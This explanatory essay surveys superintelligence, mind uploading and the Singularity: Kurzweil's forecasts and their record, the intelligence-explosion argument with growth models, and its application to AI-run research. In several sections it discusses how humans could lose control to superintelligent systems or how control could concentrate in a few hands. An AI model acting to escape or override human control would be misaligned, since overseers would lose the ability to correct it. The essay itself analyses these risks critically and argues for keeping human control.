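# Superintelligence, mind uploading and the Singularity: who would hold control, and the ethical case for limits

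## What superintelligence, mind uploading, the Singularity and human control mean

Superintelligence, mind uploading and the Singularity are three ideas about where computing could lead. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any person. Mind uploading would transfer a human mind to a computer. The Singularity is a hypothetical period when machines drive progress so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. People who promote one of these ideas often promote the others. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) gives one reason in *Mind Uploading*: humans who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological brains eventually.

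### Machines as capable as people, and machines far beyond them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable human, but definitions vary. The Swiss university EPFL lists two in its online index of concepts: a system that could learn any intellectual task that people or animals can perform, and an autonomous system that surpasses people at most economically valuable tasks. The economic definition leaves out tasks that nobody pays for, so a company could announce AGI by that measure while its system failed at tasks any child can learn.

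Artificial general superintelligence (AGSI), or "superintelligence" for short, is well above that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), defined it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program greatly exceeds every human at chess but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

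Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster; at a million times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Given enough time to read the record, people could in principle follow each thought of a speed superintelligence, but extra time might not help them follow a quality superintelligence.

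### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

Since September 2026, "super intelligence" has also had a much wider meaning in the United States, as the federal government's name for artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump announced the new name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). A week later he signed Executive Order 14434. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording.

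The order borrows the definition of AI already in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives that people set. The order does not require a system to outperform anybody, and spam filters and programs that suggest films both meet the definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term to Congress.

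Trump chose a label that specialists already used for something else, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* before the order was signed. The White House said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The change has gone less smoothly in the United States. Examples in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, include a Department of Energy announcement of awards for "Super Intelligence" in which half of the twelve listed projects have "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that reach or come close to real superintelligence.

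In practice, readers may confuse the two meanings. Senator Bernie Sanders called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, and a reader who knew only the federal definition would think the ban covered even spam filters. Spelling helps a little, because the industry usually writes one word and the order uses two, with capitals. But Giella's headline uses the one-word form for Trump's label, so it is safer to check whether the writer means a system that outdoes the best humans or just AI.

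### Whole brain emulation and mind uploading

A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Aspects of Mind Uploading* (Häggström, 2021) describes mind uploading as a hypothetical technology for transferring human minds to computer hardware. The technology would use an emulation of the person's brain, and the resulting emulated mind is called an upload.

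Emulation and uploading involve different claims, though the terms are easily confused. An emulation works if it behaves like the original, which outsiders could test by comparing their responses. Uploading adds the claim that the person has moved into the simulation. The same tests cannot settle that, because a survivor and a very good copy would give the same answers.

Chalmers describes two routes to mind uploading. Surgeons might gradually replace parts of a brain with artificial ones until nothing biological remained, or technicians might scan the brain and load the result into a computer. Either way, the upload would start with roughly human abilities. On faster hardware it could become a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is one reason uploads often come up in discussions of AI.

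### Three meanings of the Singularity

The word "Singularity" is harder to define because people use it to mean different things. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these meanings into three schools of thought and gave each a modest claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school, best known through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological progress speeds up further progress. Change is faster now than 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The school also makes a stronger claim, that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves and forecasters can therefore date future inventions fairly precisely. Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will come in 2045.

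Yudkowsky calls the second school the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole past which no outside observer can see. This school, which belongs to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that humans have always been the cleverest beings on the planet, and that a future shaped by something cleverer would be stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as it did.

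The chess example is weaker than it looks because prediction and control are separate. IBM's engineers could not predict Deep Blue's next move, but they could expect it to play well, and they could switch it off. People often treat prediction and control as one, as researchers at the University of Oxford do when they describe the Singularity as a point past which we can neither predict nor control how the world will go.

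An intelligence explosion, the third meaning, is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round making the next one faster or larger. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, imagining a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and noting that designing machines is one of those activities. The strong claim in Yudkowsky's version is that the process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. With an average of 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten in total before the process dies out, while with an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred.

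Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims about the Singularity support one another, but the strong ones contradict one another. Extending today's curves of computing power to 2099 means predicting a world that, on the event-horizon view, nobody can predict. It also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace after smarter-than-human machines arrive, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

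Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "Singularity", but Chalmers (2010) quotes an older use. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning. He distinguishes it from a looser use, for any rapid change with unpredictable results, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

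Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He described the transition as "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, which fits the accelerating-change meaning of the term. Someone who understood the word in Vinge's sense would have found the statement far more alarming. Neither meaning by itself implies that machines have escaped human control.

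### Human control, and two ways it can shift

Human control means people can decide what happens to them collectively, understand those decisions well enough to judge them, and reverse them. A community can lose any one of these abilities and keep the other two.

A town that hands its bus timetable to a computer program could lose control of it in three ways. First, the contract might let the supplier redraw routes without asking. The council could still read exactly why the hospital bus now runs once an hour, and it could cancel the contract next year, but it would no longer decide the routes. Second, the council might vote on every new timetable, but nobody at the town hall could follow the millions of calculations behind it. The councillors could return to last year's version, but they would have no grounds for judging the new one and would probably approve whatever the program produced.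 Third, the council might have chosen the program openly and understand it well, but have since let its planners go and sold the depot that the old routes depended on. It then couldn't bring back the old timetable if passengers asked for it.

A safeguard for one ability may not protect the others. A rule that a human must sign every decision does little good if the human cannot follow the reasoning, and an off switch helps only while people can manage without the machine.

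Critics of superintelligence and uploading object to two kinds of shift in control. One is loss of control, in which humanity as a whole can no longer direct or correct what powerful systems do. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace this fear to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world, and to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect them eventually to "take control". Some of the people building the technology share the worry. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Wang's remark is a judgement about what is imaginable and doesn't explain how control would be lost, but it carries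 some weight because it runs against the apparent interest of a company competing to build the technology.

The other shift is concentration of control, in which a few people gain power over others who cannot check it. Someone can still make, understand and reverse decisions, but the people affected have no say. Unequal power alone does not justify this objection. Airline pilots, for example, have power over their passengers' lives, but they answer to employers, regulators and courts.

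Whoever operates the computer running an uploaded mind could pause the upload, copy it, alter its memories or delete it, and the upload would have no way to refuse unless an outside authority stepped in. The operator could also restore the previous day's version of the upload and try a different interrogation, which a jailer cannot do with a prisoner.

Preventing one shift in control can make the other more likely. If engineers made a superintelligence perfectly obedient, it would not escape human control, but whoever gave it orders would have more power than any ruler before them. Spreading powerful systems widely, so that no small group dominates, leaves more systems that someone could lose control of.

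### A philosophical chapter on all three projects

The philosophers Diéguez and García-Barranquero (2023) discuss superintelligence, mind uploading and the Singularity together, and are sceptical of the grander promises. Their chapter, *The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading*, is the last in Lara and Deckers's collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Two decades earlier, Diéguez (2001) had criticised AI researchers' visions of a "post-human future" by asking whether anyone can control the development of technology.

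Diéguez and García-Barranquero review proposed definitions of AGSI and ask how such a system might affect human life, from collaboration to open conflict. They understand the Singularity as the hypothetical emergence of superintelligent machines that will take control of the world, and they set out criticisms of the idea. Intropi (2026), in *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that philosophers should establish empirically how realistic the Singularity is, which would reduce the hype.

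Their definition is narrower than any of Yudkowsky's three because it includes loss of control. Doubting that this kind of Singularity will happen therefore doesn't rule out losing control in other ways. Even if no sudden machine takeover is coming, people could still lose control gradually as they delegate more decisions to machines.

In the chapter, the two philosophers ask whether uploading could deliver immortality in this world, which they regard as its proponents' ultimate goal. They judge the technical possibility very remote and argue that even a success would leave serious problems, above all whether the upload would be the same person. Laboratory results could overturn their 2023 forecast about feasibility, but no amount of engineering would resolve the problem of identity.

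Their last claim, about governance, holds up best. They argue that society must make sure critical decisions do not end up in the hands of automated systems or of the people who create them. The first risk is loss of control and the second is concentration of control, and neither depends on the Singularity. Other chapters of the collection, as Intropi summarises them, describe small versions of the problem that already exist. Jorge Casillas warns that people who delegate decisions to machines forget that machines fail too, and that one flawed system can harm great numbers of people because it decides so fast. Other parts of the book discuss systems whose reasoning nobody fully understands, and assistants that may erode the skills people would need to do without them.

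Some people object that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from these present problems, an objection the University of Oxford researchers also record. Intropi leans toward this view and gives priority to whatever affects daily life now and in the foreseeable future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* also separates the two, placing automated decisions among the practical debates and superintelligence among the more abstract ones. But loan software and a superintelligence raise the same questions about who controls a decision and who can reverse it. They differ in how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could still undo it.

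The collection's chapter on regulation favours having public authorities enforce such governance. Companies left to regulate themselves may attend to only some of the risks, and only a public body can compel all of them to comply. But a state strong enough to do that could also use the systems it supervises, and its citizens would then need some way to check its power.

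## Kurzweil's Singularity and what its advocates promise

Ray Kurzweil has made the fullest case for welcoming superintelligence, uploading and the Singularity together. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he made forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He set a date for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to the subject in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to match people by 2029, uploading to become possible by about 2040, and humans to merge with their machines by 2045. He also expects microscopic robots in the blood to fight infections and replace failing organs, letting people live indefinitely. In June 2026 he was still promising that ageing could become reversible within about a decade (Hopewell, 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*).

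### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his dates on a claim about progress that he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). People use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. Success also attracts money, which speeds progress up further. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, so its growth follows an S-curve that is slow at first, then fast, then flat. Inventors then switch to another method, and a new S-curve begins. According to the law, these curves add up to one exponential, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period.

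Kurzweil draws his main evidence from computing. He plotted 49 machines across the twentieth century and counted five successive computing methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The processing speed that a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil's simplest model relates V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys, to W, the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW) and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power (dW/dt = bV). Together these equations give dW/dt = abW, so knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, which makes its growth exponential. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases.

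Kurzweil's forecast of acceleration depends on the first assumption. If doubling computing power took four times the knowledge instead of twice as much, power would rise in a straight line, with no acceleration. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. The price record of the twentieth century supports it but can't show how long the proportion will last.

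### How the curve gives 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil turns the curve into dates by estimating the speed of the human brain. He estimates that it has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection does 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. By his formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. The brain is 8 million times faster, a gap of 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, the year he gives.

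Kurzweil points out that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter. If the brain did 1,000 times more calculations than he assumed, ten more doublings would make up the difference, delaying the date by only ten years. Errors in the doubling time matter much more. With a doubling every two years, the same 23 doublings would take until 2046. The 2023 forecast was too early. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought roughly one four-hundredth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Counting the card's less precise calculations narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

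Kurzweil's 2029 prediction depends on software as well as hardware. In his 2005 book, he expected brain scans to yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Machines would then pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell a computer's conversation from a person's. Uploading a particular person would require more detail, perhaps 1,000 times as many calculations as a general model of a brain, and therefore ten more doublings of computing power.

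Kurzweil expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, as much as ten billion human brains. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged that this would transform human life profoundly enough to be called the Singularity. The date therefore depends on a judgement about how much computing is enough, since an exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off.

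Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then. When his 2024 book came out, the figure was a millionfold, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. If intelligence doubles every year, a thousandfold difference should move the date by ten years, but he kept 2045.

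### The objection that growth levels off

Many things grow exponentially for a while and then stop. The forecaster Theodore Modis gives world population and American oil production as examples, and argues that an S-curve fits real growth better than an exponential. Kurzweil agrees that growth in each technology levels off, but expects a new technology to take over every time. That has happened in computing at least four times, which is decent evidence for his view but doesn't guarantee a sixth method when the fifth reaches its limits.

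Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might keep improving but doubted that scientists' understanding of the brain would keep up. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more special cases they find, so each further step takes more work. They called this the complexity brake. Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome that specifies it fits into a fairly small computer file. But the body and its surroundings also do a great deal to shape a growing brain, so we can't judge from the size of the file how hard the brain is to understand.

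Events since 2011 have supported only part of Allen and Greaves's argument. They thought that human-level software would need a deep scientific understanding of the mind, but engineers have made a lot of progress without that understanding by training neural networks on huge amounts of text. In brain science, however, the complexity brake describes the last fifteen years rather well.

### How the dated predictions have fared

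Kurzweil's admirers often cite a success rate of 86 percent for his predictions. The figure comes from *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he graded his own 1999 forecasts for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, which he thought fair because he had made his forecasts by decade.

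Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried devices in shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objects to this looseness. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, an independent scoring, explains that two honest markers can disagree widely because they may split the same passage into different numbers of predictions, and because "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once.

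Independent assessors have been much harsher. They found his predictions for the same year, 2009, about evenly divided between right and wrong. Later, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019 from the 1999 book on a five-point scale, making 3,078 judgements in total. About 24 percent of the judgements were "true" or "weakly true", and about 65 percent "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers were not a random sample, but they had no obvious stake in the result. They agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they judged false, and most of those were about virtual reality that people could touch and feel.

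Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely in 2019. Both predictions failed that year and came true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a late success is weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses his 1999 book as one of five cases for testing ways to judge forecasts about AI. Kurzweil did make his forecasts possible to judge by writing down hundreds of dated claims, which few other futurists have done.

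Kurzweil's predictions about AI itself have been his most accurate. In the 1980s he forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In 2001 he predicted that computers would read and understand documents on their own in the 2010s, and then go on to read all the world's literature. Large language models do something close to this, and arrived only a few years late. His date for human-level AI also looks much more reasonable now than when he first gave it. He said in 1999 that a computer would do anything a human can by 2029, as he reminded Science Friday in 2024. AI systems now hold conversations, write software and do original mathematics. They are still far from doing everything people can do with their hands, and 2029 is three years away.

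If Kurzweil's 2029 prediction turns out right, it will be partly for the wrong reason. He called copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get the software for machine intelligence, though he also mentioned training neural networks on documents, which is what worked.

Kurzweil's predictions about brains and bodies have mostly failed or are badly behind. Scientists have no working model of a whole human brain, and computers do not run on the carbon nanotubes he expected by 2019. He also expected that by 2030, robots the size of blood cells would be able to scan the brain from inside its capillaries, and nobody is close to building them.

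Biology is slower partly because bodies take time to respond. In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026) reports that Altman admits experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data is scarce. Sanders mentions a 320-patient trial of rentosertib, a lung drug that a company found with generative AI. The trial runs for 52 weeks, which a faster computer would not shorten.

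### Merging as an answer to loss of control

Kurzweil does not claim that people as they are now will stay in charge. In the 2001 essay, he wrote that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that our hand on the plug is an illusion. In the 2005 book, he defined the Singularity as a period when "human life will be irreversibly transformed", which rules out one part of human control, the ability to reverse a decision.

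Kurzweil answers that people will merge with the machines. Implants and nanobots would gradually add artificial thinking to biological thinking until the two formed one mind. Humanity would then be the superintelligence, so no separate one could overrule it. He still holds this view: *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he talked about merging the smartphone with the brain at an event in September 2026. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he describes such growth ("We expand how we think") as the definition of being human.

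Kurzweil's own forecast makes this answer doubtful. He expects artificial intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. The biological part of a merged mind would then contribute almost nothing, so the person would be in control only if the artificial part counted as that person. Kurzweil thinks it would, because he sees a person as a pattern that can survive a change of material. The philosopher Susan Schneider disagrees. She warns in Fortune that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

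Even if Kurzweil is right about that, somebody still has to make and maintain the hardware. At the September event he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto that wants to deliver magnetically controlled particles to the brain through the nose. A cap with magnetic coils would then read the activity of neurons or stimulate them. Oreskovic reports that the company has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice and showed a cap that did not work. Subsense hopes to sell a medical product first and a consumer product later.

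A customer of such a company would depend on it for repairs and security updates, and whoever controlled the cap's software could stimulate the customer's neurons. The company could also abandon its customers, as the American firm Second Sight did around 2020 when it ran short of money and stopped supporting the artificial retinas that more than 350 blind people had received. Some recipients later lost their artificial sight when the devices failed. Somebody whose memory ran partly on rented hardware would find it harder to leave the supplier than a phone owner, who can put the phone down or buy another brand.

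Kurzweil expects superhuman minds to look after people who decline to merge with machines, serving them as "transcendent servants" with only a trivial part of their power. These people might live comfortably, but they wouldn't have control. They could not follow or undo the decisions of enhanced people, and they would keep their comforts only as long as the enhanced wished to provide them. Merging would therefore protect people from losing control to machines only by letting enhanced people gain control over everyone else.

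### The movement and its resemblance to religion

Some of Kurzweil's readers want to help bring about the Singularity. Mark Potts, a member of a futurist group called the Extropians, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the Singularity, and it later came to mean someone who works to make it happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the movement's principles in 2000 and co-founded an institute to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine might not be kind, and he turned to making AI safe, so some of the best-known warnings about superintelligence have come from within the movement.

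Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in California, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training, according to IEEE Spectrum. As a co-founder, Diamandis has a reason to think well of Kurzweil's record, and *Futurist predictions* quotes him calling Kurzweil's 86 percent accuracy score "stunning". He was still promoting the figure in 2026, in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, without mentioning that Kurzweil had graded his own predictions.

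In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared these hopes with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. In both, the present world is deeply flawed, a great transformation is coming soon, and the saved will live in new and better bodies. Kurzweil answers that his forecasts come from data on computing. This is a fair reply to the comparison, because a prediction can resemble a prophecy and still be true.

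Geraci's comparison is more useful against the idea that the Singularity is bound to happen. Kurzweil's curves describe what engineers and investors chose to do in the past, and people could choose differently. Anyone who thinks the outcome is certain has little reason to ask who should be allowed to decide it.

### What company leaders promise now

Heads of AI companies now talk about the Singularity too, though they are vague about when it happens. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity. Sanders reports that in a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said we are "on the eve" of it. Because he went from saying it had arrived to saying it was still ahead, the term is not much use for measuring progress.

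In 2025 Kurzweil wrote that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. In the December interview he predicted an end to the common cold and said that AI might design space elevators and nanobots. He also said that in 20 or 30 years people would look back and not believe how bad life had been.

But in the same interview Altman said he wanted governments to cap how far machines may outstrip human intelligence, so that people can still understand the machines and predict the future. He was not very confident that AI could start improving itself without human input while "nothing goes wrong for people". He wanted the cap even though he calls himself a natural-born accelerationist and his own company would have to obey it. He doesn't think it has to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter", but he did not explain how they would catch up. Kurzweil also relies on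 people getting smarter, but he would let the machines go ahead in the meantime.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries about who will own superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he promised everyone an AI of their own and criticised rivals who want to direct the technology centrally to automate all valuable work. He expanded this into a 6,500-word essay on 10 August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Zuckerberg manifesto sketches out Meta's ambitions for world-changing AI technology* (2026). Zuckerberg argues in *The Future is for Everyone* that people have never agreed on what makes the best life, so neither a superintelligence nor a few experts should decide it for them. Altman asks "aligned to whose values?" in Fortune, raising the same worry about obedient AI.

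Zuckerberg's solution is to give everybody a personal agent that works day and night on its owner's health, career and hobbies. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". Such a balance could help against a single company or government with its own superintelligence, but it does little to prevent loss of control.

It is also unclear how balanced the power would be. Meta would offer a free version and auction extra compute, which Zuckerberg says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction gives compute to whoever is willing and able to pay the most, so a hedge fund could outbid a village school that needed it more. The Chinese technology site Huxiu argues in *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) that the plan could end in a more centralised platform than before, because personal superintelligence needs enormous infrastructure, which gets cheaper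 with size. Zuckerberg also wants to release models openly, which would let other companies run them without Meta's permission, but very few companies can afford the data centres they would need.

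## The intelligence explosion argument and AI-run research at Anthropic

Kurzweil got his dates by extrapolating from the progress of human engineers. The intelligence explosion argument concerns what happens to the pace of progress once machines take over the engineering. This is now a practical question for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because Claude does a growing share of the research that goes into the next Claude model.

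### The argument in Good, Vinge and Chalmers

In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, the first machine to surpass people at it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because people would then depend on the machine for the means of controlling it.

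In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge argued that animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by testing plans in their heads. Machines that ran such tests faster still would create a similar gap. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also wrote that the forecast might fail if nobody managed to automate design work, in which case computers would become very powerful and then stop improving.

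Chalmers turned the idea into a formal argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote "AI" for a system of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

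It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way. An effective ban would be a defeater, so his argument doesn't show that AI++ is inevitable.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The first two require machines to reach human level and go a little past it, which AI systems have already done in some fields. The third requires a long run of further improvements. Chalmers bases it on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 percent more capable than themselves, that machine can build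 one 10 percent more capable than itself, and after 49 generations the newest machine is over a hundred times as capable as the people who began. But if each gain is only half the size of the last (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), capability levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

### When the researchers speed up with their computers

None of this specifies a pace, but in 1996 Yudkowsky published a calculation that does, based on speed alone. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes another two years of the researchers' own time, but only one calendar year because they now think twice as fast. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... sums to four years. After ten doublings, the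 researchers run about a thousand times faster than at the start, and about a day and a half remains before the four-year mark.

No real machine reaches infinite speed, and the calculation fails much earlier if any part of the work doesn't speed up with the computers. If six months of the original two years are spent waiting for a factory to make the new chips, successive doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and they can never take less than six. Computers would still improve far faster than before, but the calculation would no longer give a date at which their speed becomes infinite.

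### Adding diminishing returns

Yudkowsky's calculation also takes every doubling to be equally hard, which is rarely true of research. A model from the economics of growth allows for this. Let S be AI capability, measured by how much research the AI can do, and suppose that AI does all the research. Then:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

The constant k sets the starting pace. The return to research effort is λ (lambda), which means that useful research effort rises by a factor of 2^λ when capability doubles. λ falls below 1 if extra researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same equipment. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. After each doubling, the same percentage gain takes 2^β times as much effort. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

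With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the research and keep getting better at it.

| Months for each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for five |
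|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 |
| λ = β | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| λ = 0.5, β = 1 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 135 |

So a feedback loop is not enough for an explosion. All three rows describe AI that improves AI, but the process runs away only in the first. This happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1.

### Thorstad's objections and the estimates

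The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument's defenders have not given enough evidence for their conclusion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he says that a claim of sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence needs very good evidence, because few things grow like that for long. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to invent a computer while the average person invented nothing much. Thorstad replies that this is evidence about a single step from a single starting point, whereas the explosion requires the same pattern over many generations of machines.

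Thorstad also points out that good ideas get harder to find, and cites the standard evidence. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that keeping up the usual doubling of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That rise doesn't rule out an explosion, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. Difficulty therefore rose about 15 percent per doubling, which makes β only about 0.2. If chips had been doing their own research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, λ would have been far above β. For the American economy as a whole, the same method puts β at about 3, which would rule out an explosion. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but how much harder they get per unit of progress varies enormously between fields.

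For software, estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of the threshold for a runaway. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, slightly too low for a runaway. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a midpoint of 1.2. If λ is 1, a ratio of 1.2 makes β about 0.83, and if the first doubling takes 12 months, the whole series of doublings takes about nine years. Davidson and Houlden expect something faster because they think fully automating research would shorten the first doubling. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Because their range for λ/β includes values well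 below and well above the threshold, these percentages rest more on judgement than on measurement.

Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits, bottlenecks, and the gap between better machinery and better results. For the last, he cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that chess programs and weather forecasts needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains. A defender can answer that "steady" depends on the scale. Chess players use the Elo rating, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Bottlenecks are a more serious problem than this objection, which is hard to settle either way because nobody has a natural unit of intelligence.

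### The limits set by chips and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and that takes compute. A million brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it. Better researchers might ease this limit by reasoning their way to fewer and smaller tests, or they might find that only a full-sized training run answers the question.

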